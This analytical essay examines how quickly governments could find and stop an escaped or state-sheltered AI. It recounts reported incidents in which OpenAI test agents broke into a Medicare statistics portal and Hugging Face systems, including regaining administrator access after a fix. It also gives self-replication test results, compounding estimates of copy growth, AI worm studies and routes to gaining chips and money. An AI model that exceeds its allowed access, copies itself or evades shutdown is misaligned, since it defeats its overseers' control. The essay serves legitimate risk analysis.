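On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read files that were not public. OpenAI discovered this in August while reviewing old tests after the Hugging Face affair, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). It knew by 11 August, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). On 1 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister and did not report the breach. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. It wrote to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*.

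OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave a parliamentary inquiry much the same reason in October and said the company had learned to pass on even partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his testimony that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts.

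The government then had its own delays, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. After the weekend, on 15 September, they confirmed the weakness, rated the incident "low" in impact and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, at 5:26 pm. The portal went offline at 6 pm. The prime minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September. That afternoon someone in the responsible minister's office asked whether the agency had involved Australia's AI Safety Institute and was told it had not.

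| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| First known access until the victim acted to stop it | About 4.5 days | 89 days |
| First known access until OpenAI recognized its agents | 11 days | 54 days |
| Recognition until OpenAI told the victim | Same day | 30 days |
| OpenAI's message until the prime minister's office knew | Does not apply | 9 days |

Most of the 39-day delay between OpenAI's discovery and the briefing of the prime minister's office was avoidable. OpenAI could have phoned a minister in August. Services Australia could have checked its mailbox more often and told other agencies before finishing its own tests.

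The 54 days before the discovery look less avoidable, because OpenAI had to search records of billions of test and training runs. It now spends more than $500,000 a day on such reviews, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. But it needed to search those records only because nothing had raised an alarm at the time. OpenAI has since begun monitoring its models in real time during tests. Kwon told the inquiry that this had allowed the company to alert New South Wales to another break-in within 48 hours.

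Governments might still be able to respond in less than two days, since all of these incidents were fairly mild. The Medicare agent reached no patient records, as far as anyone has found, and officials who had rated a breach "low" had little reason to wake the prime minister. If an AI had shut down hospitals, they would presumably have moved faster. But an escaped AI might do nothing alarming while it was copying itself. The early signs could look more like the Medicare breach, and officials might handle them just as slowly.

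### When the host would prefer not to find out

In both cases, the organization running the agents had an interest in finding out what they had done. OpenAI had the logs, could stop the tests at any time, and was free to call the victims. It may also have feared publicity, but it looked for the evidence and eventually handed it over. Kwon agreed that Australia might otherwise never have discovered the Medicare breach.

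A government that was sheltering an AI could conceal all of this by keeping inspectors out of the data center, destroying the logs, or forging evidence that pointed to someone else. We don't know how long attribution would take against that kind of resistance. The 2026 incidents are a poor guide, and they probably make attribution look faster than it would be.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut it off without OpenAI's help, and its own investigation found the name of an OpenAI server. The victims of a sheltered AI might likewise trace an attack to a particular network within days. It would be much harder to prove that the host government knew about the AI and had decided to let it run. The government could say it hadn't known, and for the first few days this might well be true.

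### Why governments would wait for an answer

Governments could in principle act before they knew who was responsible, but an exercise run by RAND, an American research organization, shows why they would hesitate. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in the spring of 2025. Participants played the principals of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Each two-hour run had two turns.

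In the first turn, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set about a week later, the participants learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled and that were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

What the participants wanted to do in the first turn depended on whom they blamed:

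- If China had done it, they saw an act of war, and wanted to move forces to forestall a Chinese attack elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help at once in locking down networks before the AI spread further.

A government can't mobilize against China and also ask it for close cooperation on network security. Acting on a wrong guess about who was responsible would be worse than losing a few days, because it could make an enemy of the country whose help was most urgent. Attribution is therefore a different kind of delay from an unread mailbox, since leaders who cut it short would run a greater risk of doing the wrong thing.

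RAND wrote the week between the turns into the scenario and gave participants the answer without requiring them to investigate, so that week can't be used to estimate how long attribution takes. The results also reflect who took part. According to RAND's table, current or former American officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest. One group was all officials, while another had only one. No foreign government took part, and no state in the scenario was protecting the AI.

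The participants did identify steps that made sense whoever was to blame, including strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications and isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised. Governments could take these steps while still investigating who was responsible. But a government can take most of them only within its own borders. Isolating a data center in another country against that country's wishes is coercion, and a government would want to be fairly sure of its facts before trying it.

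### The fastest authorizations

Once governments agree on whom to blame, they can authorize a response in days. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The UN Security Council demanded a withdrawal the same day, and on 6 August it passed resolution 661, which banned almost all trade with Iraq, with thirteen votes in favor and Cuba and Yemen abstaining. Nobody had to investigate who was responsible, because the Iraqi army was occupying Kuwait City. The Cold War was also ending, and the Soviet Union, which had been Iraq's main arms supplier, had joined the United States in condemning the invasion on 3 August.

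Navies still had to enforce the ban at sea, and the Council did not authorize them to stop ships until 25 August. The sanctions did not achieve their aim, and the war that drove Iraq out ended almost seven months after the invasion.

The response to Libya in 2011 looks even faster when measured from the Security Council's vote. On 17 March the Council passed resolution 1973, which allowed states to use force to protect civilians from Qaddafi's army, and French aircraft attacked two days later. The Arab League had asked for a no-fly zone on 12 March, which made it awkward for Russia or China to use a veto. The countries that wanted to intervene also had ships and air bases within reach of the Libyan coast. But Qaddafi's crackdown on protesters had begun in mid-February, about a month before the strikes.

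The strikes achieved their immediate aim of stopping Qaddafi's forces from retaking the rebel city of Benghazi. The wider war lasted until October, when rebels killed him. Benghazi is a more encouraging precedent than the wider war for stopping an AI in a known building, because aircraft could destroy tanks on an open road without waiting for Qaddafi to change his mind.

India attacked Pakistan in 2025 without a vote at the United Nations. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in the part of Kashmir that India controls. The next day India suspended a water-sharing treaty with Pakistan and closed the main land crossing. On 7 May, 15 days after the attack, it struck what it called terrorist camps in Pakistan and in the part of Kashmir that Pakistan controls. India's forces were already in place along a border they have guarded for decades. After earlier attacks by militant groups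 based in Pakistan, the Indian government also had little doubt about whom to blame. Pakistan denied involvement and called for a neutral investigation, but India did not wait for one.

The strikes led to four days of fighting between two nuclear-armed states. They hit sites that India associated with militant groups, but they did not hit the gunmen. On 28 July, 97 days after the Pahalgam attack, Indian forces killed three men whom the government identified as the attackers near Srinagar, on India's side of the Line of Control. A government rushing to punish an AI's host could make a similar mistake by hitting the data centers it knew about while the AI was running somewhere else.

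Good intelligence can make the military response faster still. In April 1986 the United States bombed Libya ten days after a bomb went off in a West Berlin nightclub popular with American soldiers. It had intercepted messages that implicated the Libyan embassy in East Berlin. Speed did not bring lasting success in that case either, as the Lockerbie bombing came less than three years later.

Authorization doesn't have to take weeks. It was quick in these cases because the culprit was obvious or the attacking government had made up its mind, because nobody powerful stood in the way, and because forces were already nearby. A dispute over a sheltered AI might lack all of these advantages. Governments have not agreed on what counts as sheltering one, and the host could plausibly deny doing so. A host that was a permanent member of the Security Council could veto any resolution against itself.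 Governments can avoid some of this delay by settling the terms of a response before they need it, as they did in the 2015 nuclear agreement, which allowed them to restore sanctions on Iran. They can't as easily change the veto or the reluctance of weaker states to threaten stronger ones.

### What a willing host still has to do

Even a host state that gave in at once and sincerely wanted the AI gone would have to find every machine running it and shut the AI down without cutting off anything essential to the country.

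Turning off a system that officials have already found is usually quick. OpenAI began stopping its tests five and a half hours after the 19 July alert. Services Australia took the Medicare portal offline the same day its experts confirmed the weakness, although its executives first discussed what the shutdown would disrupt. That decision was easy because the portal only published statistics, and ministers would need longer if the AI were helping to run the banks.

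Finding everything that has to be shut down takes more time. After OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents, it set out to shut down the whole family of research models behind most of the activity. By 23 July its staff had reported that all work involving those models had stopped, and they had locked down the weights. Six days later they shut down another version that had since turned up. OpenAI describes it as "low-traffic", so it may have escaped notice. The search took ten days from the first shutdowns, even though OpenAI owned the models and had brought in outside experts to help.

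Most data centers belong to private companies, so a government searching for the AI might need new legal powers to enter them or order a shutdown. The participants in RAND's exercise doubted that even the US government could carry out a targeted shutdown of vulnerable machines on short notice. They thought the government would need cooperation from the companies that built and operated the machines, and some of those companies were abroad. Syria had a much easier task with Öcalan because its security services knew where he was.

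A host could also believe in good faith that it had dealt with the AI and be wrong. OpenAI's responders thought they had fixed the problem when they brought the rebuilt server back online early on 6 July, but agents were using it to reach the internet again less than 47 hours later. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Shutting down the earlier agents would not have prevented this, because the material would still have been there.

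Finally, governments would have to agree on what to do with the weights. OpenAI moved the versions it had shut down into restricted storage, which is reasonable for a developer that wants to study what went wrong. Foreign governments would probably insist that a host state delete its copies instead, and negotiating how to verify the deletion would lengthen the response even if the AI had already stopped running.

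## How fast an AI could copy itself beyond reach

OpenAI took ten days to find and stop every version of a family of its own models that it wanted to shut off. A host state that gave in to foreign pressure would have to make a similar search, possibly while the AI was still making copies. The number of copies to find would depend largely on whether the state had helped make them. A government can copy an AI the way anyone copies a large file, but an AI without that help has to break into other people's computers or find the money to rent some.

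### Copying with the host's help

The files are small enough to move quickly. Qwen3.5-122B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, takes up about 119 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. A gigabyte is eight gigabits, so a one-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer it in 119 × 8 = 952 seconds, or about 16 minutes.

Larger models take proportionally longer to copy. "122B" means the model has 122 billion parameters, or weights, and its file uses roughly one byte for each. Companies seldom publish the size of their most capable models, so the rows for one and ten trillion parameters are illustrations that assume the same one byte per parameter. All the times assume the connection runs at full speed.

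| Model | File size | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 119 GB | 2.6 hours | 16 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| 1 trillion parameters | 1,000 GB | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 trillion parameters | 10,000 GB | 9.3 days | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |

The host could also avoid using a network. Even the largest file in the table would fit on a few hard drives, which an official could take across the country by car without creating network traffic that a foreign intelligence service could notice.

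Getting a copy running is routine work for engineers, and an AI might manage it alone. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had direct access to the target machine and so did not have to break in. One with 32 billion parameters copied itself successfully 70 percent of the time, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). A host state that opened its own data centers to the AI would give it the same access.

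A cooperative host could therefore have copies in several cities within a day or two, probably before other governments had agreed on a first demand. Bombing one building would then achieve much less. But the host could still reach copies in a government vault, and its leaders could have every drive destroyed if they changed their minds. So persuasion could still work, although foreign governments would struggle to confirm the destruction.

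The host government risks losing track of the copies. An official might keep or sell a drive containing one, and an AI with access to the state's network might send out copies that nobody had ordered. After that, even a sincere government could not promise to hand over every copy.

### Breaking into other machines

Air and colleagues at the security lab Palisade Research studied the harder route in more than 1,000 runs. In each run, they gave an AI agent a single prompt telling it to break into another machine, obtain login details, and install a complete model there along with the software that lets it work as an agent. Nobody helped the agent after that. The researchers counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

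The tests covered open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's servers. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model doing the copying | What it copied | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 runs | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% |
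| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% |

Each replication took between 30 and 60 minutes. To test whether a copy could make further copies, the researchers also started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the copy in Finland made one in India. Each target had a different weakness, which the agent had to discover. The three replications took 2 hours and 41 minutes, about 54 minutes each, and the researchers then ended the experiment.

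The copies in Finland and India were still within reach, because the owner of a hacked server can switch it off once somebody notices, and most governments would presumably help. A copy is out of reach only while it stays hidden, or if it lands in another country that refuses to act. Air and colleagues point out that moving so much data and using so many chips leaves signs, although both are normal in companies that work with AI. They also cite the security firm Mandiant's finding that companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. If an AI needs an hour for each copy, it could make many in that time.

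### How far the tests are from the open internet

The agents had several advantages that an escaped AI would lack. The researchers gave them each target's address and made sure it had suitable chips. Each target had one weakness that was fairly easy to exploit, had no defenses such as intrusion detection, and stored login details in places where real attackers rarely find any.

The closed models also skipped a step. They had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's. To copy itself, a closed model on its developer's servers would first have to steal its own weights. The sheltered-AI scenario assumes that this has already happened, because the AI is running in the host's data center, although the host might keep the weights where the AI cannot read them.

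In a controlled version of the experiment, the success rate also fell with each hop. Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 19 percent of runs at the first hop, 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third, again excluding refusals, which were common. At the third hop the model refused in 327 of 421 runs, so it succeeded in only about 1 percent of all runs. An AI that had escaped to spread would presumably not refuse, and people can train an open-weight model further to stop it from refusing. The run across three continents worked, but a single run can't show how often such a chain would succeed.

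All the agents were following instructions, so the results measure ability, not inclination. Evidence on inclination is mixed. According to Air and colleagues, a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when running a computing service under pressure. Britain's AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests.

That institute (UK AISI) tracks this ability with a set of tasks called RepliBench, which include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud provider. On 11 of the tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. UK AISI still judged models "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because the tasks are simplified and an AI would have to complete all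 the steps in sequence undetected. UK AISI designed RepliBench mainly to rule replication out, since a model that fails the component tasks probably can't replicate. A model could pass them and still fail to carry out the whole process.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "Speculative" because the two studies it reviewed had conflicting results. However, the review stops at models from mid-2025, when Opus 4 scored 6 percent in Palisade's setup, so it does not count against Opus 4.6's 81 percent. Its more lasting point is that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities both realistically and responsibly. They cannot, for example, release a self-copying AI onto the internet to find out how far it gets.

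Some of the advantages in Palisade's tests may matter less for newer models. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face found their own way into a working company's systems. They were not trying to install themselves there, so the break-in is evidence only about hacking, not the rest of the self-copying process.

### From one copy to many

Small differences in the success rate turn into very large ones if every copy makes further copies. Suppose each working copy makes one attempt an hour and succeeds with probability p. The expected number of copies, including the original, is then

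expected number after t hours = (1 + p)^t

After 12 hours, this gives an average of about 2 copies, counting the original, at a success rate of 6 percent, 31 at 33 percent and 1,240 at 81 percent. At 6 percent, the original has a 48 percent chance of failing all 12 times and remaining the only copy.

Palisade has built a public simulator on the same principle. Using the measured times and success rates and an unlimited supply of targets, it produced 13,000 replicas for Opus within 12 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. The researchers call this an upper limit. The formula gives nearly the same number, about 13,300, if each attempt takes 45 minutes instead of an hour. At 30 minutes, the fastest time Palisade measured, it gives 1.5 million. The formula is not much use as a forecast because its result goes from a thousand to over a million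 within the measured range of one input.

Compounding the 81 percent is also a problem because Opus 4.6 was installing a weaker model, Qwen, and the copies would have had to continue at Qwen's rate. If Opus and each Qwen copy made one attempt an hour, and the Qwen copies succeeded 19 percent of the time, there would be about 30 copies after 12 hours, not 1,240. The larger figure would apply only to an AI that could copy itself as reliably as Opus copied Qwen, and whose copies could do the same.

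The supply of targets is limited too. Suppose the AI can break into only 200 machines with suitable chips, and each attempt targets one of them at random. An attempt on a machine that already has a copy achieves nothing. The figure of 200 is invented because nobody knows the real one.

| Success rate per attempt | After 12 hours, no limit | After 12 hours, 200 machines | After a week, 200 machines |
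|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2 | 2 | 198 |
| 33% | 31 | 28 | 200 |
| 81% | 1,240 | 197 | 200 |

With the limit, growth at the 81 percent rate is fastest around the ninth hour, when the AI passes 100 machines. It then slows because most attempts are wasted. At the lower rates, the limit makes little difference in the first 12 hours.

The last column matters more for coercion, which takes weeks at best. Given a week, even an AI that fails 94 percent of the time takes over nearly every available machine. The model understates what defenders could do, since it assumes that nobody finds a copy or repairs a weakness all week. But it suggests that over such a period, the success rate measured in the experiments matters less than the number of machines within reach, which the experiments don't measure.

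In an actual network, growth was slower than the formula implies. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and used an open-weight AI model to plan its attacks. In 15 trials on an isolated network of 33 machines, it spread to an average of 20.4 machines in seven days. Under the formula, with a limit of 33 machines and a success rate of 33 percent, it would have spread to almost the whole network within a day.

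The worm's growth was roughly linear at first, then slowed as only the difficult machines remained. It never grew exponentially, even though every machine had at least one weakness and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. But copies kept retrying machines on which others had failed, so the worm kept spreading even though only 44 percent of its break-in attempts worked. Its model was also small enough to run on one chip and weaker than the best available.

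### How many machines are within reach

Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable servers with the right chips is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Only a small share of the servers exposed to the internet have these chips, but the two classes that Guan and colleagues used have shipped in the millions over four years. Many of those chips are presumably in data centers whose owners watch them closely, so the number of easy targets could be anywhere from dozens to many thousands.

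One very good exploit, a way of using a software flaw to take control of a machine, could raise that number overnight. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, examine worms that people might build with AI assistance and identify the main bottleneck as "elite exploits", which work on widely used software, give the attacker extensive control, and spread without anyone clicking on anything. In 2017, hackers leaked several such exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, the WannaCry worm used them to infect hundreds of thousands of computers, even though an accidental kill switch halted it after seven hours.

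Most people can't develop an exploit like that, but it is getting easier. In 2025 and early 2026, Halstead and Righetti asked experts when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to do it within three months. The experts' median answer was 2031, and a group of skilled forecasters gave a median of 2029. The survey came before Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is much better at writing exploits, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. In September 2026 Willison quoted a team at Calif Research that had worked with AI to attack phones through an incoming call, which the victim did not have to answer. The team wrote the first working exploit in about two days and turned it into a worm in another week. People chose the target and supervised the testing, so this was not an AI spreading by itself.

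A worm could infect a million phones without creating a million working copies of an advanced AI, because a phone can't run a large model. Guan and colleagues designed their worm with this in mind. Of their 33 machines, 28 had no suitable chip, so a copy of the worm on one of those had to send its requests to a machine that could run the model. Infected machines without suitable chips give the AI more places to attack from, but they can't run the model themselves. Counting every infected computer would therefore exaggerate how many places the AI could survive if somebody shut down the machines that can run it.

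For an AI based on an open-weight model, the weights may already be widely distributed. In some of Palisade's runs, the agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from their own machine. A government could not cut off that supply by searching the host's data centers. It could only try to stop the copies running with the escaped AI's instructions and memory.

### Stored, running and fully capable copies

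A stored copy needs only disk space. The AI could make one within minutes or hours with the host's help. Without that help, it would need only a hacked machine and time for the transfer. Opus 4.5 got the weights onto the target in 32 of 37 runs. A hidden copy is enough to prevent the AI's erasure, and the AI could easily make one before foreign governments had identified the host.

A running copy, or replica, needs software and chips with enough memory as well as the weights. Under the definition in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an AI has replicated itself only when it has deployed such a copy. Getting a copy running used to be much harder than moving the weights. Opus 4.5 moved the weights in 32 runs, but only 6 of those ended with a model that answered. UK AISI found a similar weakness in 2025, when models were better at obtaining money and computing time than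 at installing themselves on a machine and staying there. But Opus 4.6, released about three months after Opus 4.5, moved the weights in 35 of 36 runs and got a working copy in 29.

The skill needed to set up a copy is unlikely to hold AIs back for long. Guan and colleagues tested this step separately, on machines with their own chips, and their worm installed and started the full system in 22 of 32 attempts. The hardware requirement is harder to overcome. Qwen3.5-122B needs two high-end Nvidia chips, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent, while Qwen3.6-27B runs on one older chip for $1 to $2 an hour.

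A copy at full capability would have to work as well as the original and at a similar scale. No published experiment has come close to this with a leading model. Air and colleagues acknowledge that the most capable models may need specialized infrastructure and far more hardware than the ones they copied.

An escaped AI might use a weaker substitute instead of a full copy of itself, such as a smaller model trained to imitate it or an existing open-weight model installed to carry on its work. Opus 4.6 in effect did the latter in Palisade's tests. A weaker substitute could still do harm, and it could keep a stored copy of the original safe until better hardware became available. But it would be worse at hacking and staying hidden, so the authorities would have a better chance of finding it.

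Even a copy as intelligent as the original would do less work on less hardware. An AI that handles thousands of tasks at once in the host's data center could handle only a few on one hacked server. Shutting down that data center would therefore set the AI back until it found comparable hardware elsewhere, even if copies had already escaped abroad.

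## How fast an AI could gain resources and make its host depend on it

An escaped AI could probably copy itself more easily than it could find good hardware to run the copies. It could rent some hardware within days, but a large supply takes months or years to build, even for a government that wants to help. The host might come to depend on the AI well before that supply is ready, because an AI can do useful work for a ministry on a few hundred chips.

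### Money and rented chips

One copy of the larger model that copied itself in Palisade's tests runs on two rented chips, which together cost $8 an hour, or about $5,800 a month. A thousand copies would cost about $5.8 million a month, which most governments could easily afford. An AI without a government's help might earn enough to rent chips for a few copies by writing software or finding security flaws for paying customers.

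Theft could bring in far more. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. That would rent about 43,000 high-end chips for a year at $4 per chip per hour. The thieves were people backed by a state, and no AI is publicly known to have done anything similar. Spending the money would also be harder than stealing it. A month after the theft, Bybit's chief executive said most of it was still traceable, and a company renting out tens of thousands of chips would want to know who the customer was.

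How fast an AI could gain resources also depends on who controls the chips. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, cites an estimate by the research firm Epoch AI that the United States and China control roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. If both governments ordered their companies to find an escaped AI and cut it off, it would have few places left to rent chips on a large scale. Small customers are much harder to spot, so an AI that needed only 20 chips might keep renting them under false names for months. The resource window would then have closed, because the AI would no longer need its host to survive, but 20 chips would run only ten copies of a medium-sized model.

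### Chips, buildings and power

Elon Musk's xAI says it took 122 days in 2024 to get 100,000 Nvidia chips running in Memphis, Tennessee, which makes the project one of the fastest large data center builds on record. The company had billions of dollars, an empty factory to house the chips and a supplier willing to sell. It also brought in gas turbines because the local grid could not provide enough power at first. Most governments would take longer. The European Union is rich and faces no embargo, yet Nolan reports that the EU's proposed law on cloud computing and AI aims to triple data center capacity over five to seven years.

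Electricity hardly limits a small operation. A high-end chip needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a thousand of them need about 1.5 megawatts, which a few large diesel generators can supply. A data center with 100,000 chips needs about 150 megawatts, as much as a small power station produces. Foreign governments could find a site like that from the air and cut off its electricity.

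Making new chips takes longer still. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. An AI might speed up the design work, but the factory would still need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to make. If coercion works within weeks or months, an AI will not have its own chip industry by then.

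Foreign governments can slow the growth of a host's computing power by refusing to sell it chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has since both tightened and loosened the rules. Anthropic, which has an interest because it competes with Chinese developers, argues that stricter controls would help democracies keep their lead. Some chips get through anyway. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. At $30,000 each, that is around 5,000 chips, or a twentieth of what xAI installed in Memphis. That many chips could still run 2,500 copies of the model in Palisade's tests.

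An embargo also leaves the host with the chips it already owns. If the AI is running on those, export controls limit how much it can grow but do not stop it.

### Shelter without chips, and chips without shelter

The hosts least vulnerable to sanctions tend to have the least computing hardware. Taliban-ruled Afghanistan sheltered bin Laden through years of sanctions, but it had little electricity and almost no modern industry. An AI in such a country would be fairly safe from foreign police but would have hardly any computers to run on.

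Countries with more hardware usually depend on others for it. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that India's national AI program has deployed over 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, and that all of them were imported. It also reports that 90 percent of India's AI computing takes place on American servers. A government in that position could offer an escaped AI a lot of computing power, but the United States could take much of it away. That government would also have more trade to lose than the Taliban did.

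Large data centers are also exposed to attack. During the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Gupta calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure.

This trade-off between shelter and computing power does not hold for the United States or China. Each has nuclear weapons and enormous computing resources, so an AI sheltered by either would have strong protection and plenty of computing power. An AI might also get around the trade-off by keeping its weights in a country that refuses to cooperate with foreign governments and renting chips in countries that don't know they are helping it. Foreign governments could then do more by pressing the companies that rent out the chips than by pressing the host.

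### What an AI could offer a government

No government is publicly known to have used an escaped AI, so we have to infer what such an AI could offer a government from the work governments already give to AI and human hackers.

Cyber operations would probably bring results first. Anthropic's Mythos, released to selected organizations in April 2026, can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into a working attack. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), foreign governments and businesses clamored for access so they could secure their own code. Within days, an escaped AI with similar skills could begin repairing its host's networks and attacking those of other countries.

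AI is already useful in military planning. The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organizing intelligence, passed satellite images and drone footage to Anthropic's Claude and other language models. The models helped identify possible targets and draft one-page reports for commanders, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*.

An AI could also help a host evade sanctions. A United Nations panel reported in 2024 that it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. Few poor countries have hackers as good as North Korea's, but an AI might supply that skill. This help would be most valuable to a host under heavy sanctions, so sanctions meant to make the host give up the AI could give the host another reason to keep it.

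Scientific research would take longer to benefit the host. A government can use a list of software flaws within hours, while a new drug or weapon has to be tested and manufactured. The promise of a breakthrough might still persuade a leader to keep the AI, even if its research had not yet produced anything useful.

### How long the Pentagon took to give up Claude

The best-documented attempt to remove an AI from a government involves Claude, an ordinary commercial product. Its developer, Anthropic, refused to let the US military use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

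The Pentagon missed the deadline. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff were still using Claude for intelligence work and operations against Iran until a few days before the department announced that it had stopped (Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). The announcement came after a federal appeals court upheld the ban on 25 September (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*), so the removal took about seven months. Two weeks before the ruling, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the classified work was nearly ready to move.

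The technical step of swapping models takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* The delay came from what people had built around Claude. Palantir, which runs Maven, had used Claude to write many of its prompts and workflows and had to rebuild parts of its software. Any replacement also needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. One contractor's chief executive told Reuters that recertifying a system could take 12 to 18 months, according to Air Force Times (2026). In March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to begin the transition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

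Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building things with Claude. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the dispute would end before the deadline. Similarly, if a host's president agreed to shut down an AI, his officials might delay while they waited for him to change his mind.

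It is harder to establish how quickly the dependence developed. Claude received clearance for classified work in late 2024, and Anthropic announced a $200 million defense contract in July 2025. By the time of Hegseth's order, less than eight months after the contract, some staff had no convenient substitute. One official said people had gone back to searching data by hand in Excel. In this case, dependence took months to develop. A small government with fewer approval rules might become dependent faster, particularly during a war.

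The seven months don't show how quickly the Pentagon could have removed Claude in an emergency. Nobody there thought Claude was about to do something catastrophic, so the department could keep using it while preparing a replacement. But a host that doubted foreign warnings about its AI would feel similarly little urgency, and even less if the warnings came from its enemies.

### The June 2026 shutdown

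The same American government got two newer Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, shut off within a day. Anthropic had released them on 9 June 2026. They were versions of one model, but Fable had stronger safeguards and was open to the public. Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the US treasury secretary about it on 11 June.

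At 1 pm the next day, officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models offline, according to an Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The deadline passed with the models still running. The formal order came at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order banned access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 pm.

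*When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, links the 90 minutes to the letter, but in the Axios timeline they came in the earlier call. The shutdown came about nine hours after that call and less than five hours after the letter. Either is much faster than the weeks or years governments have needed to get a fugitive from another state.

The government could move quickly because it had legal power over an American company that knew where its models were running. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it. A host state would have similar power over data centers on its own territory. Foreign governments would have it over any of their own companies that were renting chips to the AI, but not over the host.

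Politicians in allied countries reacted within four days. British MP Al Carns said hospitals had been piloting the model and researchers had been studying it. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong but that his country should "build out and diversify". A former French prime minister compared AI to electricity. Companies hurried to sign backup contracts with non-US suppliers of open-weight models.

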